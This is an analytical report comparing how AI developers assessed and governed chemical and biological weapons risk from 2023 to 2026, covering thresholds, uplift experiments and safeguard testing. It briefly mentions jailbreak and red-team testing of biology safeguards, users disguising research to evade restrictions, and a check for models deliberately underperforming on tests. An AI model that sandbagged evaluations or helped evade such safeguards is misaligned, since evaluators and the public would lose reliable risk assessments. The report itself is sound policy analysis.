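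The argument about competition is reasonable, but Anthropic was more hopeful about the same rivalry in 2023. In its response to the UK, it suggested that if other labs adopted policies like its own, they might compete to solve safety problems, in a "race to the top".

In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group, accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" by making the change. Khlaaf also thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as fraud and ordinary chatbot errors. This criticism applies to the bioweapons thresholds in every version of the policy.

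Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. But the closest thing to such a warning in version 1.0 is the emergency clause about a rogue state. Ordinary competition between companies is a much weaker reason to drop a promise, and a reader of the 2023 response would not have expected it to be enough.

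Anthropic has revised the text several times since. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In May, it changed the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". It issued version 3.4 on 8 July.

### Suspected misuse and the missed UK test

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Volz explained in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the scientists meant harm. Research that leads to a vaccine can look much like research that leads to a weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts anyway, because missing a real attempt could do so much harm.

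In one case from May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for work that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. Anthropic was particularly worried because the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic said the scientists had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but it did not identify them, their countries or most of the organisms involved.

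Andrew Weber, who had overseen nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, was one of two former US officials who read the report before publication. He described the cases as state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, though Anthropic itself was less certain, according to Volz. If Weber is right, the cases are closer to the skilled teams in Anthropic's newer threshold. They do not fit the threat the company expected first in 2023, when it designed ASL-3 mainly around non-state attackers. Weber wanted companies to limit models this capable in biology to trusted researchers.

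That month Anthropic also faced questions about how much outsiders could check. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.1, but lets vetted users do sensitive biology and cybersecurity work that Fable blocks. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. That restriction does not fully explain the decision, because it had also applied to Mythos 5, which the institute did test.

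Anthropic and the institute had worked closely before. In 2024 Anthropic gave the institute a model before launch. MLex, a regulatory news service, understood it to be only the second model the institute had received that early from any developer. A year later, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that deeper access made government testing more effective.

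Anthropic gave no public reason for the change and had not replied to ITPro when *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* was published. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working with Anthropic. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent safety tests compulsory. Neither the 2023 response nor version 1.0 of the policy had promised the UK government a test before release.

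## What did OpenAI report about chemical and biological testing?

OpenAI's response to the UK included findings from weapons-related tests of two released products, GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3, but OpenAI was still planning its policy for more dangerous models. Anthropic had sent a finished policy and linked to a blog post for its biology results.

### The GPT-4 tests

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked outside experts to test whether the model could give people the information they needed to develop, acquire or disperse weapons. The experts worked in dual-use fields: nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical. They chose questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. Research took less time with GPT-4, and in some cases the model saved several hours without loss of accuracy.

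OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. It thought the main danger was that the model could produce public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert.

Most of this account came almost word for word from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report published with the model seven months earlier, so the government learned little about GPT-4 that was not already public. The card itself contained more detail. OpenAI wrote in it that the model's information was most likely to help individuals and non-state groups without scientific training. The model could modify some known biochemical compounds, including harmful ones, and identify mutations that affect how a pathogen causes disease. It also gave useful feedback on testers' plans for acquiring the necessary items.

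The card also reports that testers could not get GPT-4 to design new biochemical substances. Its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, especially when testers asked for multi-step instructions. The wrong answers often sounded convincing, and the untrained people who stood to gain most from the model were the least likely to notice the mistakes.

In its response, OpenAI said that after the cybersecurity tests it had trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious hacking requests. It did not describe a similar step after the weapons tests, but the card includes an example in which an early version of GPT-4 answers a request about making a dangerous chemical at home and the released version refuses.

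### What the GPT-4 result can support

OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4. Their subjects ranged from economics and law to chemistry and biological risk. OpenAI did not say how many of them worked on weapons. It acknowledged that the testers were mostly highly educated or experienced in industry, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

The card's section on weapons doesn't give the number of questions, the average time saved or the method of measuring it. "Several hours" could refer to two questions or twenty, and perhaps none of them concerned biology. If the experts did the searching themselves, the result is also weak evidence about novices, who search differently and may not know when they have found the right answer. OpenAI had built repeatable numerical tests for hate speech and advice on self-harm, but its weapons findings came from experts probing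 the model and describing what they saw.

One of those experts, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours with the model, mostly using a version without the safety training. Kahn mainly studied disinformation, hacking and attacks on military data, and did not find the model "that scary". *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023) also reported that no one had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with other methods. OpenAI's comparison was therefore probably informal.

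Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with the weapons testing, said the company had tried to inform well-meaning readers without informing bad actors. That aim is a good reason to withhold the questions, but publishing the number of questions or testers would not have helped an attacker.

The tests are reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could sometimes speed up weapons-related research, but they do not show how much time it usually saved or who benefited. OpenAI had not asked the testers to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model. The card was still unusually open for its time. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Gaulkin that he had not seen a developer give such concrete findings about a real system before.

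### The DALL-E 3 tests

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes tests in the same four fields. Testers checked whether DALL-E 3 could draw diagrams or visual instructions that would help someone make or acquire a weapon. They found minimal risk, because the images were inaccurate, the system refused some requests, and an attacker would still need materials and equipment. The card includes two of the images, both scientifically wrong.

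The card names 16 outside testers but does not say which of them tested for weapons risks or how many images they requested. OpenAI gave more detail about its test of 500 prompts asking for pictures of public figures. The share of images showing one fell from 2.5 per cent in an early version to zero after new safeguards.

The finding of minimal risk also depended partly on DALL-E 3 being bad at science, so the finding could not be applied to a better model. In March 2025 OpenAI introduced an image generator that it described as "significantly more capable" in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). It could reliably put text into pictures, which a useful technical diagram usually needs.

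### What OpenAI promised

In its response, OpenAI promised a *Preparedness Framework* that would describe how it tested for catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological threats, and what it would do about them. OpenAI avoided Anthropic's term, "responsible scaling policy", because a model can become much more capable without becoming much larger. Until the framework was ready, OpenAI relied on existing checks, such as the Deployment Safety Board that it shared with Microsoft and that had reviewed GPT-4.

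A new team, also called Preparedness and led by Aleksander Madry, would do the testing. OpenAI announced the team at about the same time. In December it had only four people, including Madry, who hoped to expand it to 15 or 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*.

OpenAI made no promise about dangerous training data. It said it filtered out material such as hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly collect personal information. These examples did not include information about weapons, but the UK's letter had not asked about it. OpenAI later listed redacting data as a possible safeguard, and did so again in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), without saying what it had removed.

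### The channel between companies

OpenAI's other promise in its response concerned the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had founded that July with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI had started a working group there to create a confidential way for AI developers to warn each other about dangerous capabilities. The group's first subjects included CBRN, self-replication, deception and manipulation. If one company found that its model could help with a biological weapon, others could check their own models before the finding became public.

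The channel took a long time to set up. OpenAI's February 2025 report on its progress since Bletchley described the Forum's technical papers and $10 million safety fund but did not mention the channel. All the member companies signed an agreement the following month, 17 months after the response. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that experts and lawyers had spent the past year settling its scope and legal protections.

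The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to break into a company's systems
- "capabilities of concern", including any that relate to developing CBRN weapons

By February 2026, the members had shared these kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology questions that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum did not say how many warnings the companies had exchanged, or whether any had led a company to change or delay a model.

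In 2023 OpenAI wanted the channel to reach "other AI labs" as well as the leading ones, but the agreement covers only Forum members. In June 2026 the six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by the Forum's director, Meserole (2026). The same six companies, along with Inflection, had answered the UK's request. In its February update the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Until that happens, a developer outside the Forum has no right to a warning, even if its model has the same problem.

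### The December 2023 thresholds

OpenAI published a trial version of the framework on 18 December 2023, less than two months after promising it. OpenAI (2023) set four levels of risk for CBRN weapons and scored each model before and after adding safeguards. The score after safeguards determined what the company could do next.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do with it |
|---|---|---|
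| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Release it |
| Medium | Meaningfully help existing experts create a known threat | Release it |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or meaningfully help anyone with basic training create a CBRN threat | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone create a known one, or complete the whole process without a person | Safety work only |

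A model that could help a student who had taken one introductory biology course make a weapon would score High before safeguards. If filters and refusals lowered the score to Medium, OpenAI could release the model. Otherwise, the company could continue developing it but would need strong security against theft.

These levels were much more specific than anything in the response, but they still depended on the word "meaningfully", as Anthropic's policy depended on "substantially". For hacking, OpenAI gave the example that a model might reach Medium if it more than doubled the speed of key tasks. It gave no such figure for CBRN, even though its main finding about GPT-4 had been that the model saved time. It called all the levels from Medium upwards "speculative" and expected to revise them.

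OpenAI planned to test models whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase. OpenAI also promised to have qualified outsiders audit the results. A Safety Advisory Group of staff would recommend what to do, but OpenAI's leaders would make the decision and the board could reverse it.

### The uplift experiment

The Preparedness team soon tried to measure uplift properly. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4.

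Participants had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and a marking scheme. The markers did not know who had used GPT-4. They scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy, based on whether it included the necessary steps, and out of 10 for completeness, based on the practical details.

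Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning they could easily have arisen by chance. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

GPT-4 may still have helped participants, because an experiment with about 25 people on each side of a comparison can reliably detect only large effects. By the usual statistical rule, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. OpenAI also counted the participants who scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, the level it set for increased concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4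 on almost every task, though these differences could also have been due to chance.

The results for students are harder to interpret. OpenAI gave only the experts a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, although the students were more relevant to the framework's High level, which was partly about people with basic training. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

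OpenAI had told the UK government that GPT-4 could shorten research by several hours, but in the experiment it found no evidence that the model saved any time. Both results may be right. Each task took only 20 to 30 minutes on average, so GPT-4 could not have saved hours on any of them. People using GPT-4 also tended to write longer answers, which may have used up time they saved on searching. But the claim about hours deserves less weight, because the earlier comparison behind it had neither a published method nor average times, while the experiment had a control group and published results.

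OpenAI turned off GPT-4's web browsing and other tools and tested people working alone. It asked them only to write plans, so the results could not show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory. The company presented the study as an early version of a "tripwire" that would signal a need for more testing, but admitted that it did not yet know how much uplift should set it off.

### The 2025 revision

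The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025, kept biological and chemical capability as one of three areas the company would track closely, along with cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons without classified information.

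The new category covers chemical and biological weapons, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them to judge the whole category, reasoning that a biological attack could do more harm. This is a sensible use of limited testing time, but a model could be better at chemistry than at biology, and a biological test might miss that. OpenAI still promises safeguards against both kinds of weapon.

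OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had made no practical difference. High now depends on how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021 did. Like Anthropic's baseline, this one excludes today's rival chatbots. Under the 2023 definition, a model could also reach High by enabling an expert to develop any new threat. That ability now counts only toward Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous.

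OpenAI may release a model at the High level once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2023 OpenAI said independent experts would audit its test results, but in 2025 it promised outside testing only if it thought a release needed it and testers were available.

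The revision also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic used a similar argument about competition when it rewrote its policy ten months later.

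### The first models treated as High

In June 2025 OpenAI still placed o3, one of its most advanced models, below the High level in biology, according to the technology site BGR. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and run code. OpenAI treated the model as High for biological and chemical capability, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in May.

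By then OpenAI was also testing its safeguards against biological misuse more thoroughly than it had in 2023. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that most skilled red teamers cannot judge whether a biological answer is harmful, and most biologists have little experience of getting around a model's safeguards, so the company paired them for its most sophisticated tests. The UK's AI Security Institute began testing these safeguards in May 2025 and covered both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, according to OpenAI. The UK government, which had requested the company's 2023 response, could therefore check some of its work directly.

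OpenAI has since tried to make its models useful for defence against biological threats as well. Its plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, includes special access for vetted experts and support for vaccines, treatments and early warning systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, covers all four CBRN risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), although the 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked only the chemical and biological ones.

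In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates each subject separately, so this does not mean that Astra is equally dangerous in biology. To reach Critical in biology under the 2025 definition, a model would have to be able to help an expert develop something comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

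## What did Google DeepMind say it was preparing?

Google DeepMind wrote a longer response than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it had no weapons tests to report. Most of what it told the UK about biological weapons described plans, because it was still developing its evaluations for dangerous capabilities and thought existing models were unlikely to need the new safety methods it was working on.

### Where weapons come up

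The company referred to biological or chemical misuse five times, always briefly. In the introduction, it listed developing weapons ("e.g. biological, chemical"), along with hacking, deception and manipulation, among the things that researchers thought future AI systems might plausibly do or help people do. It did not mention chemical weapons again.

Google DeepMind had four priorities for new dangerous capability evaluations: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. It did not describe any of the biosecurity tests or say when they would be ready.

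The evaluations Google DeepMind already ran on released language models focused on content safety and on fairness and inclusion. It also had tests for "generation of dangerous content", which may have included some questions about weapons. But content tests mainly show whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had asked experts to assess how much weapons knowledge their models contained.

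The fifth reference is in a passage on bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Google DeepMind suggested that AI developers could use them to find cases where a model helps someone "assemble a bioweapon". Google had recently extended its own bounty programme to AI, but Google DeepMind did not say whether the programme would pay for such a report.

Google's AI Principles also ruled out building weapons. This limit applied to Google's own products, so it did not cover customers who misused a chatbot. The rules for customers included a general ban on "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities".

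Google DeepMind wrote far more about the benefits of AI in biology. Its section on "AI for Good" covers AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaMissense, which predicts whether certain genetic mutations are likely to cause disease. The company had consulted outside experts about the risks of releasing AlphaFold's database but did not report what they thought.

### The risk-category scheme

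On responsible capability scaling, Google DeepMind described a scheme it was "exploring". It would assign each frontier model to a category of potential risk, and each category would have its own recommended safeguards. The process had four steps:

1. Before training, the company would choose a provisional category by comparing the model's expected performance with that of similar models it had already assessed. It would allow a margin for error.
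2. During training, it would check that the model was not doing significantly better than predicted. Models in some categories might already need safeguards at this stage.
3. After training, it would apply the safeguards for the provisional category.
4. Anyone who wanted to relax the safeguards would have to submit the model to a committee of experts. The committee could change the category after looking at evaluations, red teaming and other evidence.

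Models in the lowest categories would go through the company's existing checks. Safeguards for riskier models might include strict security, tracking where a model was in use so that the company could withdraw it, and an internal review before anyone extended its abilities.

The best feature of Google DeepMind's scheme was that it started with safeguards and required developers to have evidence before removing them. Anthropic's policy strengthened a model's safeguards only after test results raised concern. Google DeepMind's approach was better suited to biology, where a test can easily miss a dangerous ability.

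But nobody could have used the scheme to decide whether a model was too dangerous in biology or chemistry. Google DeepMind did not say how many categories there would be or what would put a model in each one, and it set no chemical or biological threshold. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, a group of senior leaders, could recommend whether a project should continue, but the company named no test result that would lead the council to recommend stopping one. The provisional category also depended on what the company knew about earlier models, and it was still developing the biosecurity tests that would have provided that knowledge.

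### Why it set no threshold

Google DeepMind warned that evaluation was "much harder than it looks". The industry had no standard safety tests, and a test can stop being a good measure once developers aim for a high score. The company described thresholds as value judgements, and thought there needed to be a legitimate process for deciding what score is safe enough for release and which kinds of knowledge are too risky for a model to provide. It also pointed to practical and legal obstacles to testing in real-world settings such as a *wet lab*, where people handle chemicals and biological material.

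The point about laboratories is the strongest of the three reasons, and Anthropic's inconclusive trial the following year supports it. The other two are weaker. Immature tests are a good reason to set a provisional threshold with a wide margin, which is roughly what Anthropic had tried to write. And a company that leaves out the threshold still makes the value judgement every time it releases a model, without telling anyone where the limit is.

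### The first biology thresholds

Google DeepMind set its first thresholds less than seven months later, in version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024. It called them *Critical Capability Levels*. Each describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if the company added no safeguards.

Google DeepMind had two thresholds for biology. A model would reach the amateur level if it was capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", increasing that person's ability to cause severe harm compared with other means. It would reach the expert level if it could significantly help someone with a PhD or more to develop a new threat that might cause a very serious incident. The company did not yet have a threshold for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it was already testing its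 models in all three areas.

Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The compute interval was longer than Anthropic or OpenAI had promised, so to compensate, Google DeepMind planned to design tests that gave a warning well before a model reached the threshold.

The framework dropped most of the 2023 scheme, in which models got a provisional category before training, with safeguards to match. Instead, Google DeepMind would wait for a test to give a warning and then write a response plan. If the safeguards were not ready, it would put the model on hold or take extra steps, such as running more precise tests. The framework set thresholds for dangerous biology capabilities and listed several levels of security and other safeguards, but it did not match any of them to those thresholds.

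### One threshold for all CBRN weapons

The company has rewritten the threshold twice since then and added a lower one:

| Version | When a model reaches the threshold | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | It significantly helps amateurs develop known biological threats, or experts develop new ones | None assigned |
| 2.0, February 2025 | It significantly helps people with few resources, so that they are much more able to cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon | Level 2 |
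| 3.0, September 2025 | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale" | Level 2 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, with a lower "tracked" level for significant but not severe harm | Level 2+ for the main threshold |

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons but dropped the separate threshold for models that help experts. OpenAI and Anthropic still have a threshold for models that help skilled people develop new threats.

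This version also tied safeguards to the threshold for the first time. Before a general release, a governance body inside the company would have to approve a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk to an appropriate level. For security, Google recommended the second level on RAND's five-level scale, reasoning that people with few resources probably could not steal a model's weights. But a more capable thief could steal the weights and post them online for anyone to use, and Google itself warned that a leak could be "highly damaging".

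Google presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its decision to adopt them might depend on whether other companies did too. Anthropic and OpenAI later made similar arguments about competition.

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) changed the threshold to measure expected harm, which depends on both how likely an attack is and how bad it would be. This is closer to a true risk threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" the definitions to pick out the threats that needed the strictest controls. Expected harm is the right thing to worry about, but outsiders can hardly check it because Google did not publish the "reference scenarios" it uses to estimate the harm or give a number for "severe".

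Version 3.0 required an approved safety case before any external release, not just a general release. Its threshold measured how much help a model added compared with a world without generative AI. But once a model had crossed the threshold, Google could treat a release as less risky if another company already offered an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy was meant to prevent this kind of excuse.

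Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced the tracked level in April 2026. A model that reaches it needs a review of the remaining risk before release, but not a full safety case. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups, which partly addresses the risk of theft by more capable attackers.

The same version says little about outside checks. Google "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The UK's guidance did not include this condition. A review of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and stronger security but called the new section on governance "thin". The reviewer also thought the company still relied too much on its own judgement.

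### What Google found in its Gemini models

Google has applied these thresholds in its reports on its Gemini models. The first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model was already out, but that the safety information a spokesperson had described as "forthcoming" a week earlier had not appeared. When Google published its results, it said the model had not reached the CBRN threshold. According to the AI Agent Index, a database about AI agents, Google found that the model produced detailed technical knowledge about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, but that no Gemini model could "consistently or completely" get someone through the most difficult stages.

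Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came closer to the CBRN threshold. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that Deep Think set off the early warning, and that Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the threshold. Google later concluded that it had not. When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, it applies safeguards in case it has. This brings back some of the caution of the 2023 scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI made similar decisions in 2025.

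Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, did not set off the warning, even though it scored significantly higher than earlier models on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Google had since moved to version 3.0, which it described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The new definition and methods therefore explain the change, rather than a less capable model. Google kept CBRN safeguards on the model as a precaution.

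Google DeepMind based the decision on much broader evidence than anything it had described in 2023. Experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and compared Gemini's help with what they could find on the web. In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, Gemini mostly saved time by summarising public information, and its answers lacked the detail or correct sequence of steps an attacker would need. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable, but added little to what was already online.

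Outside testers, whom Google did not name, reached similar conclusions. Those who tested chemistry and biology found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training but gave others little help and sometimes made them do worse. Other testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

Google also considered early results from a randomised wet-lab trial, the kind of test it had called difficult in 2023. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, which the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded. Novices carried out laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google counted the trial among the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give attackers enough help to reach the threshold, but published no figures from it. The trial tested an older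 model, so it is only indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro.

Helen King, vice president of responsibility at Google's AI laboratory, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that Google still had not found a model at the critical level by July 2026. She said the company would not launch such a model without appropriate safeguards. That promise covers release, but version 3.1 allows Google to continue developing a model that has crossed the threshold if it judges the security of the weights adequate.

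King spoke as the company announced a programme to help governments and researchers detect and respond to biological threats. The programme gives trusted partners wider access to Google's models. Google classes this access as a "low-risk" restricted release, which its framework allows without the full test against the CBRN threshold.

Google's testing has continued to expand. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has about 12 pages on CBRN risks, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. It includes a separate assessment against the new tracked level and a check on whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly. Google also tested how well its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse withstood jailbreaks.

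## What did Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Inflection say?

The other four companies wrote four sentences between them about biological or chemical weapons. Inflection wrote two, Microsoft and Meta wrote one each, and Amazon wrote none. Only Meta reported a test result. None of the four set a threshold for these weapons or described a safeguard designed for them.

The four companies ran very different businesses, which partly explains why they wrote so little. Microsoft mostly sold OpenAI's models, Amazon rented out models from several developers, Meta gave its model away, and Inflection was a start-up with one chatbot.

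### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

In October 2023 the frontier models in Microsoft's products came from OpenAI. Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, ran partly on GPT-4, and business customers could use the same model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft told the UK to read its response together with OpenAI's for a full account of how the two companies handled these models.

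The companies also shared a *Deployment Safety Board*, whose review process they set up in 2021, two years before the UK's request. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or before it went into further products. Each review covered what the model could do, and staff prepared documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced its risks, including any red teaming and outside tests. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product, where it could add filters and other safeguards.

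The board had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. But Microsoft did not publish the thresholds, name the board's members or explain what would happen if the two companies disagreed. Reaching a threshold led only to a review, and Microsoft did not describe any finding that would stop a release, although the UK had asked for this.

Microsoft reported no weapons tests of its own. Its evidence for GPT-4 came from OpenAI, whose outside experts had tested the model before its release. Microsoft had worked with OpenAI on red teaming the model behind Bing Chat, so its staff may have seen or helped with the weapons tests, but it did not say so. The new measures it developed for Bing Chat covered jailbreaks, harmful content in general and answers unsupported by the chatbot's sources.

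It made sense for Microsoft to leave most of this work to OpenAI, because GPT-4 has the same knowledge of biology whoever sells it. But Bing Chat could also search the web, which might have made it better at finding the obscure public information that worried OpenAI, and only a test of Bing Chat itself could have shown whether it did.

In its only sentence on biology, Microsoft said it was preparing to have outside experts test any "new and highly capable foundation models that may be trained by Microsoft", including for biosecurity and cybersecurity. Microsoft did not mention chemical weapons, and the promise did not apply to models that OpenAI trained.

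Microsoft also supported a globally coordinated licensing system for highly capable frontier models, which it thought would let regulators regularly review how companies spot early signs of risk. This would have been a much stronger check than a voluntary policy, although Microsoft did not propose a specific test for a licence.

### What Meta found in Llama 2

Meta had tested whether its models could help people produce weapons, and gave nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons as examples. It wrote that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated".

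Meta gave no further details, such as who ran the tests, how many questions the testers asked or what they compared the model with. "Marginal" could mean that Llama 2 gave little useful help, or that it rarely gave any.

Meta wrote more about its general red teaming, which covered subjects such as human trafficking, controlled substances and bad medical advice. It had also entered Llama 2 in a public event at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people tested models from several companies. Such an event can reveal many ordinary faults, but few participants could have judged whether an answer about biology was dangerous.

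Even so, the finding is plausible. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, and according to the UK government's summary of the summit, GPT-4 gave attackers only slight help.

The claim that Meta had "mitigated" the findings is harder to accept. Meta's main method was to fine-tune Llama 2 to behave safely, but anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it again. Meta could monitor its own chatbots for misuse, but it couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies and would usually have learned of misuse there only if someone reported it. When the UK asked about monitoring misuse, Meta's entire answer was "See response above", referring to a section that lists ways for the public to report problems, including an email address for breaches of Llama's usage rules.

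### The dispute over open weights

Critics of open release start from the two problems that UK officials described in the guidance. Users may be able to remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model once it is released. Being unable to recall a model makes the loss of its safeguards much worse. If OpenAI learned that GPT-4 was more dangerous than it had thought, it could add a filter or withdraw the model. Meta could publish a safer Llama 2, but the old copies would still work. People might also find better ways to fine-tune those copies or connect them to new tools, so Meta needed to anticipate years of improvements by other people when it tested the model.

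Some of those preparing for the summit expected open models to become a bigger problem. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, thought that open models as capable as the best closed ones "may soon become a reality". Its examples of misuse included terrorists and rogue states using frontier AI to create biological or chemical weapons.

Meta argued that openness makes AI safer. It had released over a thousand models and software frameworks in the previous decade, and thought that thousands of outside contributors could find and fix problems faster than its own staff. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, for instance, had used Llama 2 to try out a draft standard for managing AI risks.

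Outside scrutiny helps most when users want the problem fixed. A hospital that runs Llama 2 will install an update that stops the model from giving bad medical advice, but someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the old version. If researchers discovered that an open model was dangerous in biology, Meta would therefore have no way to fix the copies already in use.

For biological and chemical weapons, the case for open release depends mostly on uplift, meaning how much a model helps beyond what is already on the internet. If it offers little uplift even after someone has removed its safeguards, releasing it adds little risk. Meta's "marginal" finding could have justified releasing Llama 2 if the testers used a version that did not refuse their questions, but Meta did not say whether they did.

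The finding also applied only to the models Meta had tested. Meta accepted that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but it gave no rule for deciding which ones were too dangerous to release.

Cloud companies could restore some of the missing protection. Microsoft turned on its content filter by default for the copies of Llama 2 that it hosted. The filter protected businesses from mistakes and casual misuse, but an attacker could avoid it by running Llama 2 outside Microsoft's cloud.

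### Amazon as developer and host

Amazon also hosted Llama 2 for customers on a service called Bedrock, alongside Anthropic's Claude, models from several other firms and its own Titan models. Amazon therefore had to describe to the UK both how it tested the models it built and how it policed the use of models built by others.

Amazon's response does not mention biological, chemical or CBRN risks in connection with either job. Its only reference to weapons is a customer rule about autonomous weapons, which forbids using Amazon's AI services "to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control". Yet a few months earlier, when it announced its White House commitments, Amazon had promised red teaming on "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas".

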